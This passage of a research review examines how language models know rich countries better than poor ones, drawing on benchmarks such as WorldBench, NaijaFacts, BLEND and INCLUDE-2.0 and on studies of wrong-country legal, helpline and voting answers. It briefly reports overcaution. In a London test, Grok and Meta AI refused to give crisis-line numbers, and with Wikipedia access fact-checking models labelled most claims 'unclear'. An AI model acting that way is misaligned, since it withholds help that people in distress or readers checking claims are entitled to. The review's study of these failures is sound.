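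The same filter makes some of the low matching scores hard to explain. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are successors to two of the models that had to agree on every question, yet they failed more than half of the matching task. Their mistakes also don't look like swapped rules. If a model swaps the conclusions for China and Germany, it still gets California right, so its score for each place should be well above its score for all three. Llama fits this pattern, with 28% for all three and between 42% and 78% for the individual places. GPT-5.6 scored 44% for all three and only 47% to 51% for each place, so when it failed, it usually got every place wrong. It may have replied in a form that the scorer could not read.

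Claude's 86.9% and Qwen's 71.8% are therefore better evidence about confusion between legal systems than the lowest scores. But they don't show how many mistakes came from applying the wrong legal system's rule, because the main results report accuracy, not which wrong option a model chose.

In the first task, some models scored higher on another country's rules than on American ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, scored 96% on China, 86% on California and 73% on Germany. Several smaller Chinese models also scored highest on China and lowest on Germany.

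The models were much worse at citing sources than at choosing answers, as they were for Colombia. When a question named one place, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time, but its citations scored 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary sources. Giving the models retrieved legal texts helped them choose the right answer in some settings, but brought limited gains on a score that requires both the right answer and the right source.

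## How unevenly do models know the world's countries and cultures?

Models know more about rich, heavily documented countries than about poor ones, and this was still true of models released in 2026. The size of the gap depends on the kind of fact. In one recent test, Claude Opus 5 answered 98% of questions about African politics correctly but only 26% of questions about African statistics.

### The same statistics for every country

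Countries are easier to compare on national statistics than on law, because every country has a population and an unemployment rate. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) uses 11 such statistics, which the World Bank publishes for about 200 countries. It tests 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, on 2,225 questions about these statistics, each naming a country.

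An answer to such a question can be close without being exact, so they measured how far off it was:

error = |model's answer − true value| / the larger of the two

If unemployment is 5% and the model answers 4%, the error is 0.2. It ranges from 0 for an exact answer to close to 1 for a very wrong one.

| Countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
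| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High-income | 0.346 |
| Low-income | 0.480 |

The models did badly everywhere, but the average error for Sub-Saharan Africa was 46% higher than for North America. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income. Every model had a clear gap between its best and worst regions.

Part of the gap arises because some statistics are easier to guess for rich countries. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that always answers "100%" will be right about all of these countries without knowing anything about them. But this can't explain most of the gap, because unemployment and renewable energy can't be guessed this way, and they were among the statistics with the largest differences between regions.

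One of the 20 models, Cohere's Command, also had a version that searched the web. Search cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the difference between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. This suggests that the models lacked the numbers rather than the ability to understand the questions, though the evidence comes from a single model and World Bank figures are easy to find online.

### Statistics in newer models

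The models in WorldBench are now three years old. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Statisticians and native speakers at a Nigerian university wrote 100 questions about population and health, such as the national fertility rate. It asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria.

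| Share of answers correct, all eight models | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Asked in Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, the three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on the American and British questions but 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. The country mattered more than the language. Scores in English were 29 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain, while asking the Nigerian questions in Yoruba instead of English lowered scores by 9 points. Letting the models read a question in Yoruba and answer in English changed their average score by less than 2 points, so the low scores in Yoruba were not just due to difficulty expressing numbers in that language.

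The newer test shows that a large gap remains, but its scores can't be compared with the older ones to tell whether the gap has narrowed since 2023. WorldBench gives partial credit for a near miss, while Afolabi and colleagues counted each answer as either right or wrong.

The test covers less than its 100 questions suggest, because one health survey from 2024 supplied the answers to 81 of the Nigerian questions. The models got only 8.6% of those 81 right. The survey's full report came out in 2025, which may be too late for some models' training data and could explain the low score. The researchers reject this explanation because the models did no better on questions from the 2006 census, but there were only three of those.

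They also argue that a country's prominence online can't be the cause, because models did equally well on the United States and the United Kingdom even though the United States is far more prominent. That doesn't follow, since both countries may have more than enough text for a model to learn from, while Nigeria has too little. Mor-Lan and colleagues similarly found that extra speakers raised a country's score less and less.

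The researchers' other explanation is more convincing. Nigeria publishes its official figures in tables inside PDF reports, but models train mostly on prose. British and American figures also start out in tables, but journalists and bloggers probably repeat them in prose more often.

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 between 118 and 125 questions in English about each of Africa's 54 countries. It scored 97.7% on politics, 95.8% on culture and 26.0% on statistics. Overall scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers, including its own, but the grading instructions listed which answers to accept.

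Numbers about any country are hard for models, so ignorance about Africa only partly explains the 26%. But the same model did far better on British and American statistics. A test of only capitals and presidents would show almost none of this gap.

### Events in the news

The gap also appears in questions about events in particular countries. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) has 17,370 questions in English about 22 countries and world events, plus translations of the questions about countries where English is not the main language. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions from news articles dated 2015 to April 2025, found through Wikipedia pages that list a country's notable events for each year. It also graded the replies, agreeing with a human grader on 88.5% of a sample.

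The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. On average, the models scored at least 20 percentage points lower on 12 of the countries than on the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When the researchers counted only events from before 2023, which all the models could have seen in training, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind the United States.

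Some of these figures rest on few questions. The benchmark has 4,242 questions about the United Kingdom but only 144 in English about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which 31 concern events before 2023. This difference may also make the gap look smaller than it is. A list of thousands of British events must include many minor ones, while a short Congolese list is more likely to include only the most important, which should be easier to recall.

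The size of a country's economy predicted the models' scores well (rank correlation 0.73), but its population hardly did (0.15). In WorldBench, by contrast, the size of the economy was only weakly related to error. A likely reason is that the World Bank publishes the same table for every country, whereas journalists write far more about some countries than others. Training data is similarly uneven. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which material from South America made up less than 0.2% on average.

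GPT-4.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 14 points on the full set but by only 2 points on events before 2023. Most of its advantage came from more recent training data, and it still did much better on some countries than on others. Both models are now old, so this comparison doesn't show how newer models perform.

### Checking claims from different regions

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, collected 600 statements from news stories, 100 from each of six regions. Half were true, and half were false claims that the news agency AFP had debunked. The dataset expands the one behind *Global-Liar* (2024), which had already found that models were less accurate on statements from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

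Three models labelled each statement true, false or unclear. They did this with the statement alone, with access to Wikipedia, and with the article that the statement came from. An answer of "unclear" counted as a mistake.

| Share labelled correctly | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, statement alone | 75% | 97% | 96% |
| Africa, statement alone | 43% | 66% | 67% |
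| North America, with Wikipedia | 52% | 74% | 93% |
| Africa, with Wikipedia | 19% | 24% | 58% |
| North America, with the article | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Africa, with the article | 98% | 98% | 99% |

When given only the statement, all three models were about 30 points less accurate on Africa than on North America. Adding the article nearly closed the gap, but for false claims the article was AFP's own fact check, so the models only had to read the verdict.

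With access to Wikipedia, GPT-4o and Claude scored worse overall than a coin toss, but most of their failures were refusals to decide. GPT-4o labelled 396 of the 600 statements unclear with Wikipedia, up from 184 without it. When it did give a verdict, it was right 97% of the time with Wikipedia and 94% without.

That caution still does more harm in some regions than in others. With Wikipedia, the gap between North America and Africa grew from 31 points to 50 for Claude, though it barely changed for GPT-4o. A fact-checker that labels most African claims "unclear" is of little use in Africa, even if it rarely gives a false verdict. The researchers ran these tests between October 2024 and January 2025, and all three models have since been replaced.

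### Is it a gap between the West and the rest?

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, offer evidence against the idea that models know the West and neglect everyone else, although most of these results would fit it. They asked eight models when a country's wars began, when its leaders were born, and where its national parks and UNESCO sites are. The questions cover Japan, India, China, Germany, Spain, Russia, Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom. Each question has four answer options and comes in seven languages.

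GPT-4 got nearly 80% of the questions right for the United States, China and India alike, averaged over all the languages. Several models scored higher on China, India or Japan than on Germany or Spain. But the models usually did better when asked in a Western language, even about countries where people speak a different language. GPT-4 placed 97% of the national parks correctly in English but only 60% in Chinese, so a model can do well on questions about China and still serve Chinese speakers badly.

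The comparison between countries is rougher than the one between languages. The questions are the same in every language, but each country's questions are about its own parks and wars, some more famous than others. The researchers also took their lists from English Wikipedia, which favours places that English speakers write about. All nine countries are large, and none is in Africa or South America. The study shows that models don't necessarily know non-Western countries poorly, but it doesn't show how well they know countries like Chad or Bolivia.

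All the models are now dated, and most, though not GPT-4, were small. GPT-4 had the highest average score, but that doesn't mean its gaps between countries were smaller.

### What tests of cultural knowledge ask

Reference works cover wars and birth rates but often leave out everyday knowledge, such as what people feed their children. *BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this kind of knowledge. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) gathered local questions from exams in 44 languages, and *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries.

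Two other benchmarks leave more for the model to work out. *XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) separates questions with one answer everywhere from questions whose answer depends on the place. The questions in *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describe a situation, and the model must recognise where it is set.

| Benchmark | Sample question | Who wrote the questions | How an answer counts as correct |
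|---|---|---|---|
| BLEND | "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" (with the country's name filled in) | People from each country or region | It matches an answer from any of about five local people |
| INCLUDE | A speed limit in a driving test | Mostly local examiners | It is the right one of four options |
| XLQA | "How long did it take the Twin Towers to be built?" | Authors of earlier English tests, with translations by GPT-4.1 | It matches the gold answer's wording, with a second score for partial overlap |
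| CulturALL | A question in Chinese about flowers for a festival in late August | 15 volunteers, helped by GPT-4o | GPT-4o judges that it agrees with the gold answer |

### Everyday life in 16 places

BLEND covers 16 countries and regions, including Ethiopia, Iran, North Korea, Assam in India and West Java in Indonesia. Local people proposed the questions, and Myung and colleagues turned them into 500 templates about food, sport, family, school, holidays and work. They then asked people in every place the same 500 questions. Models answer in their own words in one version and choose from several options in another, where the wrong options are answers from other countries.

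When the models replied in their own words in the local language, they averaged 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 21% for Northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. GPT-4, the best of the 16 models, scored 57 points higher for its best place than for its worst.

These gaps reflect both how much the models know about a place and how well they handle its language. For places with little online text in their language, such as Ethiopia, the models did better in English. Comparing North and South Korea helps separate the two factors, because both countries speak Korean, with some differences. GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, so poor Korean can't be the main reason for that gap. However, the researchers had trouble finding people who had spent at least half their lives in North Korea, which makes the North Korean answers less certain.

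### Local exams and newer models

INCLUDE-2.0 gives the most recent scores among these cultural benchmarks. It sorts exam questions into four kinds. The first kind has the same answer everywhere, such as physics problems, while the second has answers that vary by country, such as the voting age. The third covers well-documented local facts, such as major historical events, and the fourth covers things known mainly through local sources, such as traditional instruments.

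The table shows scores in the original language, followed by scores on the same questions in English translation. Guessing would give 25%.

| Kind of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | 81.1% / 75.5% | 78.7% / 76.0% | 77.0% / 76.0% |
| Answer varies by country | 77.7% / 69.7% | 76.2% / 71.6% | 75.9% / 67.7% |
| Well-documented local fact | 86.4% / 81.7% | 86.1% / 82.5% | 83.3% / 82.2% |
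| Known mainly through local sources | 75.2% / 63.3% | 72.5% / 63.4% | 67.0% / 60.8% |

The three models did best on well-documented local facts and worst on facts that mainly local sources record, with a gap of 11 to 16 points. NaijaFacts found a similar contrast between African capitals and African birth rates. A model can look well informed about a country if the questions only cover what outsiders write about.

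Models found questions whose answer varies by country only slightly harder than those with the same answer everywhere, but the two kinds come from different exams and may differ in difficulty for other reasons. The sorting is also imperfect, as people who labelled a sample agreed with GPT-5.5's categories 76% of the time.

The scores are averages over languages, so they don't show how well a model does for each country. They are far higher than the 12% or 21% that BLEND found for some places in 2024, but the difference doesn't measure progress, because choosing from four options is much easier than naming an unfamiliar snack. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 67.3% in the original languages, still well behind Gemini's 79.7%.

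### Questions that change with the place

In English, a question about the Twin Towers is about the World Trade Center in New York. In Korean it may be about the LG Twin Towers, and in Chinese it may be about a pair of towers in Tianjin. A benchmark that translated the question and kept the New York answer would mark a sensible Korean reply as wrong.

To find more cases like this, Roh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 3,000 English questions from older tests into seven languages, then search the web for an answer suited to each language. Where the answers differed, three people checked them, and at least two had to agree.

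| Average share of exact matches | Same answer everywhere | Answer varies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.8% | 15.0% |
| Exaone 7.8B | 20.3% | 8.1% |

All three models scored less than half as well on questions whose answer varies by country as on questions whose answer doesn't. GPT-4.1 scored 88% across both kinds, but it had written the gold answers, so this score is weak evidence of its ability.

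Gemma's score also fell in English, from 59% to 38%, even though the questions were originally in English. The questions with varying answers must therefore be harder partly for reasons other than place.

The share of questions that Roh and colleagues' benchmark classes as varying by place is also suspiciously high, at 2,356 of 3,000, or 79% (the paper prints 73.9%). Zhang and Choi estimated only about 16.5% for a set of Google searches, even counting questions that depended on time. Some difference is expected, because Roh and colleagues used other collections and counted a question if its answer in even one of seven languages differed from the English one. But one bad answer from GPT-4.1 would also be enough to get a question counted, if the people checking it let it through, so the benchmark's labels are less convincing than its idea.

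### Working out where a situation is set

CulturALL has 2,610 questions that test more than recall, in 14 languages and covering about 51 countries and regions. To answer the question about flowers, a model has to infer that the scene is in China, identify the festival, and use information about both its customs and the meanings of different flowers.

The best score was 44.48%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Without search it scored 37.9%, about the same as GPT-5 (37.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (36.7%). Lin and colleagues published the results in 2026 but chose the models from an August 2025 ranking. AI companies have released several generations of models since, so these scores don't measure how well current models do.

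The questions were also selected to be hard, so the result doesn't estimate how often models fail on ordinary questions. If at least two of three older models could answer a draft question, the volunteers tried to make it harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with a little-known hiking trail there. Finally, the researchers removed every question that all 15 tested setups answered correctly.

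The benchmark also reflects an outsider's view of some countries. The volunteers who wrote in English, Spanish, Japanese and Korean were all Chinese, and the one who wrote in Japanese had lived in Japan for a year. For another part of the material, GPT-4o turned posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, into questions about other countries. A Chinese tourist's post about Spain may describe things that a Spaniard would never need to ask about.

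### Knowing a fact and giving it unprompted

Most of these tests specify the country. WorldBench, NaijaFacts and BLEND name it, and TiEBe's prompt includes the region. *Do You Know About My Nation?* asks about particular parks and leaders, which identify the country just as well. A low score on these tests is good evidence of a knowledge gap, but a high score doesn't rule out errors in choosing which country to answer for when the question doesn't specify one.

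One question in NaijaFacts asks what NPC stands for in Nigeria's population statistics system, and the answer is the National Population Commission. A Nigerian would be more likely to ask "What does the NPC do?", and a model might then describe China's National People's Congress. A model could answer the NaijaFacts question correctly every time and still get this one wrong every time, because it doesn't mention Nigeria.

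XLQA, CulturALL and many exam questions are closer to real use, because the model has to infer the country from the language and local details. But a wrong answer has two possible causes. If a model answers the Korean question about the Twin Towers with New York's construction time, it may have picked the wrong towers, or it may lack information about the ones in Seoul. LocalNewsQA avoids this problem by testing separately whether a model picks the right country and whether it has the local facts.

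The translated questions in INCLUDE-2.0 hint at selection errors. Examiners write for people who know which country they are in, so many questions probably don't name it. Translating such a question into English removes the clue its language gave. Translation lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 1.0 point when the answer was the same everywhere, but by 8.2 points when it varied by country. One would expect this difference if the model had relied on the language to choose the country.

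Mistranslation is another possible explanation, because GPT-5.5 translated the questions and legal and official terms are easy to get wrong. For GPT-5.5 itself, the two losses were 2.7 and 4.6 points, a much smaller difference. CulturALL shows a similar drop, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 44.5% to 36.4% in English, but it has no comparable questions with a single worldwide answer. A simple test would be to add "in Peru" to the translated questions and see whether the score recovers.

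BLEND could also show which countries a model confuses, because the wrong options in its multiple-choice version are other countries' answers. Counting how often a model wrongly chose each country's answer would show whether its mistakes lean towards the United States. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because it counts wrongly choosing an American snack the same as wrongly choosing a Greek one.

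### One correct answer for a whole country

Critics of these benchmarks object that a country doesn't have one culture, so accepting only a single correct answer rewards a model for treating everyone there as alike. BLEND's data support this objection. On average, only 3.16 of the five people who were asked each question gave the most common answer.

Myung and colleagues soften the problem by accepting any answer that one of the five gave. They also treat West Java separately from Indonesia as a whole. But five people are a small sample. Suppose one person in five in a country would name a certain snack, and each respondent gives one answer. The chance that none of the five mentions it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a third of the time a model that gives this common answer would be marked wrong. (Respondents could give up to three answers, which lowers the risk.)

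Disagreement of this kind limits how high a model can score, but it can't plausibly explain a drop from 79% for the United States to 12% for Ethiopia. It matters more when two scores are close. For example, GPT-4's 4-point gap between Spain and Mexico could easily change with another five people in each country.

The objection is weaker for facts set by law. Spain's emergency number is the same for everyone, whatever their age or religion, so a benchmark should mark any other number wrong. But a single national answer can still be wrong where provinces or states make their own rules, as with the drinking age in Canada. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in CulturALL, which can't capture differences of religion, class, gender or age because it groups people by country or region.

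When a benchmark uses exam questions, the answer marked correct may be the government's. INCLUDE-2.0 includes disputed events and political or religious positions among the topics where answers vary by country, and it assumes a single fixed answer within each country. If a national curriculum teaches one account of a war, a model scores a point for repeating it, even if many people in that country reject it. The score shows that the model knows what a student there has to write, which is useful to the student, but it doesn't show that the model knows what happened.

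## Why do wrong-country answers go unnoticed?

An Australian who asks when the tax year ends and is told "31 December" has little reason to doubt it. The date is plausible, and a search could lead to an American tax guide that gives the same date. Someone who knew that the Australian tax year ends on 30 June would spot the mistake, but would have no reason to ask.

### Good writing and no named country

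Francine Ryan and Liz Hardie, who teach law at the Open University in Britain, put six questions typical of their free law clinic to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard. *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice* reports that the first answers often relied on American law without making this clear. Ryan and Hardie expect users with no legal training to assume that this law applies where they live. For most of the questions, the two lecturers had to ask "is there any English law that covers this problem?" before they got an answer based on English law.

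The chatbots could discuss English law when asked that follow-up question, which suggests that their mistake was choosing the wrong country's law. But the follow-up question only helps a user who already suspects that the first answer was about somewhere else. All the chatbots sensibly recommended getting professional help, but that advice doesn't tell users that the answer is for the wrong country.

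Ryan and Hardie also thought that good writing made the answers more convincing, though they didn't test this on users. The chatbots are several generations old, but Ceron and colleagues found that models from 2026 still sometimes present American rules as if they applied everywhere.

Many people tend to believe the answers AI gives them. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025, and about half said they used AI to search the web. Of those, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65% of frequent users.

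### Why a fact-check may confirm the answer

A fact-checker can find good evidence for "The tax year ends on 31 December" because the sentence doesn't name a country. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes adding the missing context to a claim to see whether the verdict changes. Adding "in Australia" changes the tax year verdict from true to false. But the checker first has to notice that context is missing.

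Automatic checks often split a long answer into separate claims and look up each one. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed how this fails when people share a name. A model's biography of Dick Hanley combined a swimmer's birth date with the date of death of a man known for American football. Wikipedia supported every claim, so the biography scored 100%, even though it did not describe any real person.

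Chiang and Lee group the claims that seem to be about one person, find the person who fits them best, and check the whole group against that person's page. A similar check for countries would catch an answer that mixed an American deadline with an Australian form. It would probably pass an entirely American answer given to a user in another country, because the best match would be the United States. To catch that mistake, the checker needs the user's location.

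### Why asking again may not help

Another way to look for errors is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers change. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a method that groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread. In its simplest form, the calculation is

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten replies to a question about the emergency number split evenly between 911 and 112, the entropy is 0.69. If all ten are 911, it is zero, exactly as it would be if all ten were right. The method is meant for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and not for cases where a model is consistently wrong.

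In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the entropy method separately on mistakes that a model repeated every time and mistakes that varied. They asked four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters trivia and science questions, and drew 15 extra answers to each. They scored the method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the mistakes that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones.

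This drop is largely built into the method, because an error that never varies has no spread to measure. The drop in other methods is more informative. A classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the models' internal states scored 0.86 to 0.96 on varying mistakes and 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated ones. In a wider comparison, larger models made far fewer varying mistakes than smaller models, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more.

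Repeated sampling would therefore probably miss a wrong default country if the default is strong. This is an inference, since Tan and colleagues did not test questions whose answers depend on the country. In the earlier CPS example, which used invented numbers, a model at a temperature of 1 chose the American meaning 80% of the time. Ten replies would all be American only 11% of the time, so asking ten times would usually reveal the other meaning. At a temperature of 0.5, all ten would be American 54% of the time. If the model chose the American meaning 99% of the time at a temperature of 1, all ten would be American 90% of the time.

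Curran and colleagues found fewer errors in legal answers that a model kept repeating, but they named the city in every question, so the models didn't have to guess the country.

Asking a different model is a better way to catch ordinary mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B kept repeating an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Wrong-country answers may be an exception, because the models that Wang and Suresh tested leaned towards the same countries, so a second model could easily confirm the first one's mistake.

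### Crisis helplines

People notice a wrong phone number only when they dial it, possibly in an emergency. Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski of Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots for *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They posed as someone whose condition was getting worse and sent each chatbot a series of messages based on a standard scale for assessing suicide risk.

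Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 29 chatbots, of which 24 were intended for mental health care and five were general-purpose, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers rated 15 as marginal, 14 as inadequate and none as adequate. Only 23 advised the user to seek emergency help, and 18 of those first gave a phone number for another country.

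Pichowicz explains in Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* that most chatbots gave American phone numbers. Even after the researchers supplied the location, only just over half gave the right number. Naming the location should fix an error in choosing the country, so the remaining failures probably had another cause, such as missing information or a scripted reply that ignored what the user had typed.

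Robert Hart's *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, published by the technology site The Verge in December 2025, describes a similar test from London. Hart told each chatbot about thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line number.

| Chatbot | First response to a user in London |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | Correct local helplines |
| Claude, DeepSeek, Character.AI | American helplines, sometimes with a few international numbers or a request for the user's location |
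| Earkick, Therachat | American helplines only |
| Ash | The American 988 line |
| Grok | A refusal, with a referral to an international association |
| Meta AI | A refusal |
| Replika | A reply that ignored the request |

When Hart removed the mention of self-harm, Meta AI gave helplines for Florida. Meta blamed a technical fault, and the chatbot pointed to local services when Hart tried again later. One reporter using one message can't reliably rank the chatbots, and the companies may have changed their products since.

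Missing location data can't explain all the failures. Claude and Meta AI both identified Hart's location correctly when asked, yet neither used it to choose a helpline. Miao and colleagues found the same problem with units of measurement. At least one product defaulted to American contacts deliberately. Earkick's co-founder told Hart that its web app would give them if it had no location.

Companies can fix this failure without improving the model. ChatGPT now offers local helplines that users can contact with one click, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. OpenAI works with a partner, ThroughLine, to provide them and chooses them by the user's location, so the model doesn't have to produce the number or infer the country. When Hart tested Ash a second time, its reply still gave the American number, but the app had added a box with British helplines.

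This works well for helplines because there are relatively few of them and users in crisis need the same kind of information. A similar list for every question about tenancy or tax would be much harder to maintain.

### When the rules differ within a country

A model can identify the right country and still give the wrong rule. In September 2025, Which? asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, using a UK network address. Its experts scored 228 answers for accuracy, clarity and other qualities. The tools' overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity.

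Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the tools often missed differences in the rules between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions. Which? didn't publish a count, so the report doesn't show how often this happened. An answer with this mistake is especially hard to catch because it may mention British agencies and amounts in pounds and still be wrong for a tenant in Scotland.

The test's best-known example is a different kind of mistake, a failure to challenge a false premise. Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the yearly limit for this tax-free savings account was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure and gave advice based on it, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. There's no sign that ChatGPT and Copilot confused the UK with another country.

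ChatGPT came closer to a wrong-country answer when asked about travel insurance. It said that insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries that share an outer border. That is true for travellers who need a visa, but Which? says UK residents don't need one. ChatGPT may have found the rule for other nationalities and left out the visa condition.

Americans have similar trouble with the laws of their own states. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They asked the models, in English and Spanish, 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?" The models could search the web.

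In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Most of these left out something useful, but 12% of all answers were outdated or inaccurate and could have misled a voter. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark.

Nearly every question named the state, so a wrong default assumption about location can't explain most of these mistakes. Many of the answers were correct before the law changed.

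| State | Outdated answer | Rule for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature | They have five calendar days |
| Minnesota | A registered Minnesota voter or a notary must witness an absentee ballot | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness |
| Pennsylvania | Officials can reject a mail ballot just because its date is wrong or missing | A date error alone does not disqualify a ballot |

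An outdated rule is hard to notice for much the same reason as another country's rule. It was true once, and old official pages may still support it. The models also often told voters that anyone could return their ballot for them, but some states restrict this and can prosecute violators. The advice may be right in a more permissive state, but the study didn't check whether the models had drawn on such a state's rules.

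Whether an answer fully explains a rule can also depend on whether the user already knows to ask about it. Utah asks for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, nine of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only four of those nine explained the signature check.

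De la Fuente and colleagues use "false certainty" to describe models giving definite answers to questions whose answers depended on conditions or recent changes. The sources a model cited were a poor guide to which answers to trust. Government sources made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. Missing citations were a better warning sign, since only a third of the answers without them were complete. A separate States United Democracy Center study (2026) of nearly 1,000 answers found that AI tools directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

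In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, mostly because the models left out conditions and exceptions. Readers are even less likely to notice a missing exception than a wrong date.

The researchers chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, where they expected more errors, so the 29% is not an estimate for the whole country. They also asked each question only once. They reached five of the six models through developer tools, so the public apps might answer differently.

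### Evidence of harm

These studies count flawed answers but don't measure how many people were harmed by following them. Psychologists told Hart that the wrong helpline could make someone in distress feel more hopeless, which is a reasonable warning but not an observed outcome.

The reports of actual harm are anecdotes. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025) records that Mark Pollard, an Australian, missed a conference after ChatGPT wrongly said he didn't need a visa for Chile. Citizens of many other countries can visit Chile without a visa, so ChatGPT may have given another nationality's rule, but the OECD's summary doesn't establish this. NDTV reported that a Spanish couple missed a flight to Puerto Rico after ChatGPT failed to mention the online travel authorisation they needed. There is no evidence that this omission came from another country's rules.

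People may also catch some mistakes before acting on them. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people in the UK from December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had faced a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had used a chatbot for help. Only 6% of these chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. As a group, they used an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else.

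A local advice service could well correct an answer based on American law, but a web search might confirm it. Chatbot users were also less likely than others to have consulted a solicitor (34% compared with 45%). JUSTICE has left for later research the questions of how good the chatbots' answers were, whether people acted on them and how that affected their disputes.

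## Do general test scores overstate reliability outside the United States?

A high score on a general test can be a poor guide to how well a model serves people outside the United States. Most of the questions may be about America, subjects with general names may include American law and history, and graders may not know where the user lives. The size of the problem depends on what the test covers, and these issues matter little for a test of algebra.

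### How an average can hide weak regions

A benchmark's overall score is an average in which regions with more questions count for more. If region *r* supplies a share *w* of the questions and the model's accuracy there is *a*, then

overall score = Σ wᵣ × aᵣ

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,045 English questions drawn from Wikipedia tables. Each question asks for a list of facts, such as the American college teams that went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. About 78% of the questions concern North America, nearly all of them the United States. Fifteen other countries, including India, Brazil and Egypt, have about 120 questions each, and Nigeria has three.

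Suppose a model gets 90% of the North American questions right and 70% of the rest. (These accuracies are invented.) The benchmark would report

0.78 × 90% + 0.22 × 70% = 85.6%

Now suppose that 20% of the model's users live in North America and that everyone asks about their own region. The accuracy they experience is

0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 70% = 74%

Suppose 78% of a test's questions are about North America, where 20% of users live, and a model is 90% accurate on those questions and 70% accurate on the rest. If users ask about their own region, the test score overstates their average accuracy by (0.78 − 0.20) × (90% − 70%) = 11.6 percentage points. The gap disappears if the questions match where users live or if the model is equally accurate everywhere, and it grows as the share of users in North America falls. If that share were 4%, which is about the United States' share of the world's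 population, users' average accuracy would be 70.8%.

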